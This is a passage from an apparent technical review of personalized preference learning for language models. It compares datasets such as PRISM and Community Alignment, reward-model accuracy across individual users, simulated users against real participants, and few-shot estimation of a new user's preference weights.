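The importance sliders are close to a self-reported preference weighting, and the results suggest that such weightings predict behaviour poorly. Average importance was between 86 and 89 out of 100 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness, so these sliders hardly distinguish one person from another. Opinions differed much more on whether a model should reflect the user's own values (mean 54, standard deviation 26). The importance people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response, although Kirk and colleagues note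 that the task design may partly explain this.

PRISM also shows how far a single model is from satisfying everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model was people's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels that each picked one model for the whole population. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans tended to pick models with slightly higher average ratings, but non-white participants were worse off with those models.

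#### Limits of PRISM

Everyone in PRISM wrote in English, and the sample skews white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues designed only the UK and US samples to match census data, and only on age, gender and ethnicity. They told the models to keep responses to 50 words, so that length wouldn't influence the ratings and participants wouldn't tire. Researchers therefore can't use PRISM to identify people who want long answers.

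Each participant also judged only responses to her own prompts. Some prompts coincided. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People still differed in their preferences when they asked the same question, but too few prompts coincided to separate people's tastes from their topics across the whole dataset.

The mix of 21 models creates another problem, because a reward model can learn which models people generally like instead of what each person wants. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets of PRISM, leaving out some users each time. The identity of the model that wrote a response was the strongest predictor of how well the reward model performed. The reward model favoured responses from generally popular models, and its predictions were much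 worse when an unseen user preferred a response from an unpopular one. Such a reward model can have good average accuracy while predicting poorly for people with unusual tastes.

### How much people and models vary

Before collecting a new dataset, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested whether models' responses vary as much as people's preferences do. The survey company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and picked one of four short responses. One was the default response from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Two others expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, and the fourth expressed a balance between them.

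Most of the prompts used two dimensions from research based on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. A response at the traditional or survival end scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and one at the opposite end 1. Each person's position on a dimension was the average score of the responses they chose.

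People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, almost all gave answers that combined secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

The calculation leaves out every case in which someone chose the default response, which was 61% of choices in the United States, so it doesn't show that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave that end of the dimension two of the four options.

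The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 70% of the prompts used these two dimensions, so an American who saw 20 prompts would typically have five or six usable choices, or about three per dimension. If someone picked at random among the three curated responses, their score over three choices would have a standard deviation of 0.24, so some of the spread among people is noise. The models' scores are less noisy because they average over all the prompts.

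### Widening the choice

The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that the usual way of generating candidates leaves out some viewpoints. Developers normally draw each response independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. A set of four responses drawn this way included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over the 21 models, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. GPT-4o classified the responses and agreed with the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of the curated examples.

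If each draw has a chance q of expressing traditional values, a set of four includes such a response with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁴

A result of 15% corresponds to q = 0.04. At that rate, an annotator would need to read 23 independent responses to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

Negatively correlated sampling makes a candidate response less likely if the set already includes one of the same kind. In the simplest version, a single prompt tells the model to write four responses that represent diverse values, so it can make each one different from those it has already written. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

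Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the wider choice helps a model learn a preference. They used the opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidates, and GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best expressed a given value. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, after direct preference optimization, beat its original version on that value.

| Target value | Independent responses from one model | Original PRISM responses from 21 models | Negatively correlated responses from one model |
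|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The full experiment covered four values, four training or prompting methods and two model sizes. Negatively correlated candidates gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the data made a preference learnable, but it does not show that people with traditional values would like the trained model.

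#### The Community Alignment dataset

The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons that 3,603 paid annotators made in 2025. The annotators came from the same five countries and worked in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. They first judged responses to set prompts and then wrote prompts of their own. For each opening prompt, Llama-3.3-70B generated three negatively correlated responses and one default response.

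The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, so testers can compare people's judgements on the same topics. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

Recruitment was still uneven. The instructions excluded people who don't read English. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Among the Indian annotators, 69% were men. Zhang and colleagues therefore also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it on education. A single Llama model wrote all the responses, so the choices cover only the differences in values that it produces when told to be diverse.

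### Right answers from votes and rubrics

Other benchmarks infer preferred answers without asking each user to choose one. CommunityBench, the test of 6,919 Reddit communities described earlier, infers them from votes. Reddit shows only a comment's net score, so a score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes. Lin and Wei estimate both counts from the share of upvotes on the original post. If two-thirds of the post's votes were upvotes, they estimate that a comment with a net score of 5 received about 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes. They then convert the estimated upvotes into shares of preference. This method assumes that every comment is as divisive as the post it answers, which is often unlikely.

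The four tasks are picking a community's favourite comment, predicting how preferences divide among the comments, writing a reply in the community's style, and identifying the community from its preferences. For each task, the model uses profiles that GPT-4o wrote from popular posts and comments.

Two of these scores are easy to misread. DeepSeek-R1's predicted shares were closer to the estimated ones than any other model's, but its ranking of the comments was almost unrelated to the community's, and it identified the favourite only 10% of the time, well below chance. It probably gave all the options similar shares, which keeps the average error small. GPT-4o identified the right community 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when it saw the comments without the preferences, so it must have relied largely on topic and wording. All 17 models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores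 don't show what the newest ones can do.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) starts instead from a list of about five points that each user wanted an answer to cover. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to each question that covers the user's points and another that avoids them, and a reward model is correct if it scores the first one higher. In one example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor. The right answer encourages a conversation, while the wrong one discusses only technical matters.

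Five annotators scored the answers against the lists from 1 to 5. The right answers averaged above 4.8 and the wrong ones below 1.5. The wrong answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues describe the two kinds of answer as equally good in other respects.

The most accurate reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject area. When given the user's list, it reached 98% to 99%. Other models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also from late 2025 or early 2026.

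The main test gives reward models no information about the user, so 76% measures how often a personal preference coincides with what people generally like. Some of that figure may also reflect style, because a simple classifier using only the frequencies of common function words was right 61% to 65% of the time. Adding users' past questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. Results improved when a separate model first used those questions to predict what the user would want covered.

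### Turning recorded choices into a robustness score

The four datasets allow different kinds of score:

| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Judgements per person | People per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 identified people | Median of 19 comparisons | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 identified people | Median of 67 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| CommunityBench | Anonymous Reddit voters | Unknown | Everyone who voted |
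| Personalized RewardBench | Lists of users' requirements | 1 question | 1 |

With PRISM or Community Alignment, a tester can hold out some people entirely, predict each of their choices, and calculate the model's accuracy for each person. *PEBS* (2026) includes the first part of such a test. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on data from 1,113 PRISM participants, correctly predicted 64.0% of 5,402 comparisons made by 278 others.

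Average accuracy can hide poor results for some people, so a tester should also report how much accuracy varies between people and how low it is for the worst-served tenth.

Both figures need a correction for chance. The 278 people have about 19 comparisons each, so each person's accuracy has a standard error of about 11 points. Even if the true accuracy were 64% for everyone, the lowest tenth would appear to average about 45%. With 67 comparisons each, as in Community Alignment, they would appear to average 54%. The tester can estimate the real variation by subtracting the part due to chance:

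true variance = observed variance − average sampling variance

For example, if observed accuracies have a standard deviation of 14 points and the standard error is 11, the true standard deviation is about 9. In PRISM it is probably lower still, because one unusual rating can affect three comparisons, making the sampling error larger than this formula assumes.

The tester can then average people's accuracies within each group, but the lowest of many group scores tends to be too low by chance. A low score can also have more than one explanation. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did much worse on unseen choices by Community Alignment annotators with no more than a secondary education. But nearly all of these annotators came from a second round of recruitment, so something about that round could be the cause instead.

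With several judges per prompt, a tester can tell whether a model has learned anything about individuals. If ten people split 5, 3, 1 and 1 over four responses, a model that ignores who is choosing can be right at most half the time. Accuracy above that limit is evidence that the model used personal information. The limit is too high if the tester calculates it from the same ten choices, because the most popular response would average 42% of the votes even if everyone chose at random. A fairer baseline is to predict each person's choice from the other nine.

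#### Scores by user group

In Meta's survey, people chose the default Llama-3.3-70B response 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. India's rate is 14 points below the five-country average of 49%. The alternative responses came from the same model with instructions to express particular values, so these rates don't compare Llama with its competitors.

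Kirk and colleagues ranked models from several developers separately for each group of participants. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since rankings based on only 100 people varied considerably.

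### Predicting choices and satisfying users

A model can predict all of a person's choices correctly without being able to write anything she likes. In the example of the grieving user, a model could learn which secular answer she minds least and still never offer her religious comfort. PRISM's ratings help detect such cases because they distinguish someone who rates two responses 90 and 70 from someone who rates them 30 and 10, whereas a comparison would record the same preference for both people.

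A reward model that is accurate on stored pairs may be inaccurate on the new answers a deployed model writes. Ma and colleagues tested this with six reward models. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each question, and each reward model picked one. A larger Qwen model then scored how well the chosen answers covered the user's points.

| Reward model | Accuracy on stored pairs | Score of the answers it picked |
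|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 |

InternLM2 1.8B was barely better than guessing on the stored pairs, yet only one other model picked better answers. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.26, or 0.37 when the reward models were used to train the small model rather than to pick from its answers. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. These correlations are too weak to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark predicts the quality of new answers well, although they are higher than those of two older benchmarks.

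The mismatch may be partly because the benchmark's wrong answers were written to avoid everything the user wanted, while 16 attempts by one model differ in smaller, more accidental ways. A reward model could be good at one kind of distinction and bad at the other.

Reward models have also done poorly when people rated personalized answers directly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, the predictions of several small reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used as judges, did about as well. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the problem is that they were rating answers meant for someone else. The paper concludes that ideally the user should be the judge. This means asking the same users to rate any new answers, as researchers did in the follow-up experiment with PRISM participants.

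## Simulated users compared with the people they imitate

*PRISM-X* invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025, nearly two years after they first rated model responses. The 530 who returned, born in 52 countries, each compared four language models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then did the same experiment in the role of each participant, so we can compare its choices with that person's.

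### The four models

The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as Meta released it. The pooled model was the same Llama after direct preference optimization on everyone's PRISM comparisons together, which makes it a fixed policy.

The individually tuned model learned from the same comparisons but also learned a short code for each participant, which it reads before her prompt. This is P-RLHF, the method that PAFO builds on. Each code is a weighted mixture of patterns that all participants share:

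code for user u = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

Training finds both the patterns V and the user's weights w. The weights play a similar role to a preference weighting, although the patterns they apply to are unnamed. Part of the training uses a generic code so that the model can also answer users it wasn't trained on. The experiment did not test this code because every participant had their own.

The prompted model's instructions described the participant. Some descriptions contained only demographic details, while others also included GPT-4o's summary of the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings. The model had 8 billion parameters for some participants and 70 billion for others.

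Each participant completed four rounds, three on PRISM's topics and a fourth on emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote one opening prompt, saw four models' answers side by side in random order, and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

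### What the participants preferred

The last three columns compare each model with the generic one.

| Model | Favourite opening answer | Odds of being the favourite | Rating after the conversation | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

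Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but the gap between the two is small. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, about 53% of people would choose the individually tuned model over the pooled one. That difference was not quite statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054). After the full conversations, the two models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first, and their ratings differed by only 1.5 points.

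PRISM's participants wanted contradictory things, yet training on all of them at once left the average person only 1.5 points worse off. This is encouraging for a developer who wants a single model to suit everyone. But that average could mean that everyone lost 1.5 points, or that one person in ten lost 15 and the rest lost nothing.

The pooled model also had some information about each user from her prompt. If religious people tend to ask about religion, a model can learn to answer such questions the way they like without data on who is asking. The researchers suggest that returning participants may have raised the same topics as before, which would have narrowed the gap. This would not help a user who asks common questions but has uncommon tastes.

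The gap may also understate what individual tuning can do, because most PRISM participants had supplied few comparisons, all between short answers. But the two tuned models had different training objectives, so even the small gap may not come from individual tuning. A cleaner test would give some participants someone else's code.

Prompting rated poorly mostly because of the prompts that gave only demographic details. Models with those prompts were rated 52 on average, while models that also had a summary of the person's preferences averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. The researchers say that their prompts were not optimized and that prompting probably works better with frontier models.

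### Length and flattery

The tuned models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. People tended to choose longer answers. The table shows each model's odds relative to the generic model, before and after adjusting for length.

| Model | Favourite opening answer | Adjusted for length | Ranked first after the conversation | Adjusted for length |
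|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Pooled | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Prompted | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Length accounts for nearly all of the pooled model's lead in opening choices and about two-thirds of the individually tuned model's. The researchers take the remainder as a sign that individual tuning does more than lengthen answers. The evidence for this is weak, because the 95% interval for the 1.14 estimate starts at 1.00 and the two tuned models are level after the full conversations.

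The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, since a longer answer can contain more of what a person wants. The figures for whole conversations are even harder to interpret, because people may talk more to a model they already like.

GPT-5.4 also scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the other two on sycophancy (excessive agreement and unearned flattery), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity. All three traits predicted higher ratings, even after adjusting for length.

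Multiplying each difference by its associated rating points gives a rough breakdown of the tuned models' lead of about 7 points over the average of the other two. Specificity accounts for 2.2 points, length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These are correlations, so the true effects may differ. Still, flattery seems to explain part of the tuned models' higher ratings in a one-session test, and it may not serve the same users well over months.

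### Other signs of what people want

Which model a participant appeared to like best often depended on the measure. Ratings and subscription prices gave the same top model 72% of the time, but preference measures and behavioural measures matched only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The behavioural measures were which model the participant wrote to first after the opening answers and how much she wrote to each. The pooled and generic models did not differ significantly on these measures, so a developer with only usage logs would have missed the pooled model's advantage.

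The follow-up also tested whether preferences last. Participants reread the instructions for an ideal AI model they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed these still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. This suggests that developers do not need to ask people for their preferences again every few months. But agreeing with an earlier statement is easier than writing the same one again, and 47% of participants edited theirs when invited to. Stated preferences also predicted choices poorly in the original PRISM study, so people's choices may have changed more than their statements did.

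### GPT-4o in the participants' place

GPT-4o played a participant based on her demographic details, her description of her values, and the instructions she had written for an ideal model. In one version of the experiment, it read the transcripts of her four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models on the same kind of topic and then ranked them.

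The researchers first compared GPT-4o's average rankings with the human ones. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings and gives each language model one overall strength. When GPT-4o read transcripts, the strengths based on its rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ones, but the top two models were swapped. When it held its own conversations, the correlation was 0.98 and all four models matched the human order. A high correlation is easier to reach here because there are only four models and two are clearly better than the rest.

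For individuals, the researchers measured rank agreement with Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, so for each round

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and random rankings average 0. The table compares each source with the participant's own ranking.

| Source | Rank agreement | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
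| Random order | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, human transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

The last row shows how consistent people were with themselves. This is a demanding standard because participants gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting, about the same conversations, and might have agreed with themselves less a week later. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it also ranked different material, so even a perfect imitation would not have matched every ranking.

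A simpler baseline ignores the individual and always predicts the population's average order. The human results imply that this would give a rank agreement of roughly 0.14 to 0.22, depending on whether the estimate uses average ratings or first-place rankings, and would identify the person's favourite about a third of the time. GPT-4o did no better than this when it held its own conversations, so its role-play improved little, if at all, on predicting the average order.

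GPT-4o did better with the human transcripts, naming the right favourite 40% of the time. But a transcript shows how well a conversation went, so GPT-4o may have picked the best conversation without understanding the person's preferences. Giving it someone else's profile with the same transcripts would show how much the profile contributes to its accuracy.

### Right on average, wrong about individuals

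GPT-4o's position bias helps explain how it could get the average right but individuals wrong. The table shows how often it ranked a model first, by that model's position among the four.

| Position | Participants | GPT-4o, human transcripts | GPT-4o, own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

The researchers randomized the order, so each model benefited equally from being first. The bias therefore largely cancelled out over 1,855 rounds, but it still determined many individual rankings. A tester who needs accurate individual judgements would have to repeat each one in several orders and combine the results.

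Both GPT-4o and people were also more likely to rank longer, more specific and more sycophantic conversations first, and to a similar degree. A simulator with these general preferences can identify the more popular models without any information about a particular user.

A simulator can match users' overall preferences while getting individual users wrong. This is a serious problem for a robustness test, which has to find the people a model serves badly. Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer model X to model Y. A simulator that gets this total right but assigns the preferences to people at random gives the correct win rate for X, 70%. Its predictions match the preferences of about 58 of the 100 users, but it correctly identifies only about 9 of the 30 who prefer Y.

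Suppose 20 of the 100 users belong to a religious minority and 15 of them prefer Y. X's true win rate in this group is 25%, but its simulated win rate would be about 70%, as in every other group. The worst-group win rate would then also appear to be about 70%, apart from chance variation, when it is really 25% or lower.

A simulator with some information about individuals can still miss most of the worst-served people. In an earlier example, people's win rates had a standard deviation of 20 points around an average of 55%, and the worst-served tenth averaged 20%. If a simulator's estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with the true rates, the tenth it ranks lowest has a true average of about 44%.

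Averages over real people can mislead in the same way. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. For 57% of them, the correlation with the overall ranking was below 0.1. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since one person's votes cover only some pairs of models. The result also depends on the rating method. The correlation was statistically significant for 43% of users under Elo ratings but only 10% under Bradley-Terry.

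### Conversations that people would not have had

GPT-4o's conversations differed from the participants' in topic and style. GPT-4o favoured familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration, or events after GPT-4o's training ended. A robustness test needs such topics because a single answer on them is least likely to suit everyone.

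The simulated users also resembled one another much more than the real ones did, especially when they talked about emotional wellbeing. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) cites other recent studies that found simulated users too alike.

GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 as well.

| Trait | Participants | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 7.3 | 2.3 |
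| Sycophancy towards the model | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The four models gave simulated users more sycophantic, specific and opinionated answers than they gave people, so the test measured behaviour that real users would not have seen.

The researchers also tracked how sycophancy changed from turn to turn in conversations with the two tuned models, using only those with at least three user messages. With human users, a message one point more sycophantic predicted a reply about 0.15 points more sycophantic, and a more sycophantic reply predicted a slightly more sycophantic next message. With simulated users, a more sycophantic message instead predicted a reply about 0.08 points less sycophantic.

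A simulated test could therefore miss a model's tendency to escalate flattery. The effect is small for most people, since about 90% of participants had the lowest possible sycophancy score. It matters more for the few who flatter the model or seek its approval, but an average over all users would barely reflect them.

### Newer models as users and judges

The researchers call their simulation method widely used but fairly naive, and say it does not show the limits of more advanced methods. GPT-4o also dates from 2024. More recent studies test whether newer models or special training solve these problems, though few measure individual preferences directly.

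*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the steps of personalizing an answer, one of which is selecting the facts about a user that are relevant to a given prompt. Human annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models selected 40% to 60%. In one example, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. GPT-4o's tendency to repeat details from its profile appears to be the same fault.

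Models agreed with each other more than they agreed with people about which facts were relevant. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.60 between two models, 0.43 between two annotators, and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. A tester who checks one simulated judge against another could therefore overestimate how well it matches people. Training on the annotators' decisions raised the share of the small model's selections that people also considered relevant from 27% to 61%.

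The models then wrote personalized answers using only the facts that most annotators considered relevant. The annotators rated 55% of these answers as equal to or worse than a generic answer. All five models gave the personalized answers higher ratings than people did. Some of the open models rated answers higher just for mentioning a fact about the user, which made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings.

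These inflated scores are more worrying than the weak correlation between model and human ratings, because they would make personalization look more useful than it is. The correlation with human ratings was about 0.37 for the best model judge, while the annotators' correlation with one another was only 0.33.

Current frontier models still simulate users who are unrealistically easy to help. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, where an agent uses software tools to complete a task for a user. The agent succeeded with 64% of real users, but with 82% to 84% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. Real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative, whereas these models tend to be explicit and helpful. The test measured task success, not preference, but in either kind of test, easy simulated users would make a model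 that handles difficult users badly look better than it should.

### Simulating groups

The PRISM-X result might suggest that simulators can at least be trusted with averages. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, give reason for doubt. They combined 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions, on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and asked 45 language models to predict how a population's answers would be distributed. The score is roughly

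100 · (1 − model's error / error of predicting an even split)

where error is the total variation distance described earlier. If people split 70/30, an even split has an error of 0.2. A model that predicts 60/40 has an error of 0.1 and scores 50.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than simply predicting an even split. A robustness test requires predicting how opinion divides, which is harder than picking the more popular of a few chatbots.

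Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved predictions most on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and the training made predictions worse once disagreement passed the equivalent of about a 76 to 24 split on a two-option question. Hu and colleagues explain that this training encourages a model to concentrate on one good answer at the expense of other views that many people hold.

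Predictions also got worse when the models simulated a specific group instead of the general population. The drop averaged 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, 5.0 for political groups, 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop may be smaller on ordinary questions. The pattern is still worrying because a simulated worst-group test would be least accurate for religious groups, whose values most models' default answers also tend to neglect.

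The tested models are now more than a year old. Scores rose with model size and were closely related to performance on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, so current models probably do better. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference.

### Simulators trained on human behaviour

Another approach is to train a model to behave like a user. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work out a person's likely stance, emotions and values before writing what that person would say. Its replies scored 13 out of 100 for similarity to what people had written, compared with about 10 before training. In a live test, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated versions. They judged HumanLM's version the closest 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

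Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model of the same size on PRISM conversations, rewarding it for messages that a judge model could not tell from the real person's. To test it on participants left out of the training, human judges read some of a participant's earlier messages, then tried to tell that participant's real message from a simulated one. They picked the simulated message 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect imitation, so they found the simulated messages slightly more convincing than the real ones.

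Phan and colleagues' simulators, which also learned from human conversations, made task difficulty more realistic. The agent's success rate with each trained simulator they tested was within about 10 percentage points of its rate with real users, while the gap was at least 15 points with every model that lacked such training.

All three projects improved on ordinary prompting, but none tested whether a simulator prefers the same answers as the person it imitates. A simulator could write just like someone and still choose the wrong model for them. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) similarly notes that a simulator can predict a task's outcome more accurately even when its messages contain too little to identify a particular person. It also found that one common measure of realism hardly distinguishes between simulation methods on PRISM, where all scored between 0.86 and 0.96.

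The closest test of individual judgement with newer models is *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), which asked models to predict how individual learners would rate feedback on their work. Without examples of earlier ratings, many models' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the real ratings. Adding examples improved the results in every case, and the best correlation, from Gemini 3.5 Flash, was 0.48. GPT-4o had no such examples in PRISM-X, although participants' 2023 ratings were available. Giving a simulator a person's past judgements therefore seems more promising than giving it a longer description of them, but it is possible only for people who have already supplied some judgements.

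## From the people tested to the people who were not

A developer who tests a model on a few hundred people usually wants to know how it will perform for millions of others. Whether the result applies to them depends on how they differ from the people tested.

### Four kinds of newness

| What is new | What the tester keeps out of training | Whom the test still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from known users | Some of each person's comparisons | Everyone outside the training data |
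| Users from the same population | Every comparison from some randomly chosen people | People the recruiters never reached |
| Users from another population | A whole country, language or recruitment channel | Populations that differ in other ways |
| Users who care about an unscored objective | One objective and the users who value it | Users whose concerns nobody has recorded |

Randomly splitting a dataset's comparisons tests reward models on new prompts but not on new people, because almost everyone has comparisons in both the training and test sets. Bose and colleagues show how much such a test can miss. They divided 1,286 PRISM participants into 643 known users, whose comparisons trained the reward models, and 643 new users. Each new user gave about four comparisons, which the personalized methods used to estimate that user's preferences. The table gives the share of the remaining comparisons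 that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

PAL represents each user as a blend of a few prototype tastes. On known users it matches LoRe, the method from Bose and colleagues, but on new users it does worse than a single reward model shared by all users. PAL loses twelve points on new users, and the shared model loses three even though it doesn't model individual tastes. New users probably differ in their topics as well as their tastes, so perhaps three of PAL's twelve lost points come from the topics.

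These new users still supplied some judgements. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also defines unseen users as people absent from training who later provide a few examples. Someone opening a chatbot for the first time has provided none, so the relevant figure for them is a method's accuracy with no examples.

### Learning a new user's weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, studied how many judgements a new user has to supply. Their reward model scores a response for user h as

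r_h(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_d φ_d(x, y)

As in LoRe, the model learns the unnamed features φ from many people's comparisons, then estimates only the weights for a new user. Here the weights can be negative. Estimating them is an ordinary logistic regression, so it needs little data or computing power.

The main experiments used artificial users. Barreto and colleagues chose 13 simple properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each property. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the choices of 60 such users and tested it on 500 others, without ever giving it the list of properties.

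| Judgements from the new user | Accuracy on her other choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A reward model that ignored the user was right 62.6% of the time. Users who had supplied five or fewer judgements were therefore better off, on average, without personalization. The artificial users never contradicted themselves, so real people would probably need to supply more judgements to reach the same accuracy.

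Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, did no better than chance with ten of a user's judgements in the prompt. In the study of learner feedback, by contrast, examples of earlier ratings always helped. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models applied their default standard for a good answer, in which adverbs matter little.

All 500 test users combined the same 13 properties as the training users, so this tested new users from the same population. A further experiment changed the population by varying how often training users liked each property, while keeping the test users the same. Accuracy fell for both reward models, but much less for the one that learned each user's weights.

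Reward models stood in for people in the experiments simulating groups of real users. Eight judged responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the ten from the PersonalLLM benchmark judged responses from that benchmark. Each in turn served as the new user while the others supplied the training data. With 50 judgements, the method matched or beat the generic reward model in most cases. Holding out a reward model comes closer to testing an unscored objective, since that model may reward something the others don't. But eight or ten stand-ins are very few, and each averages the tastes of many people. Barreto and colleagues expect their method to have a larger advantage with real individuals, but this remains a conjecture.

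Even a result on PRISM may rely partly on simulated judgements. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a similar method that needs several people to judge the same responses. PRISM has only one judge per prompt, so the researchers simulated more judgements until every prompt had 50.

### More people or more judgements from each

Barreto and colleagues also prove how closely a reward model's loss on a sample of people matches its loss over the whole population. For a reward model fixed in advance and a large sample, the difference is at most about

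√(2g · (W/n + B) / m)

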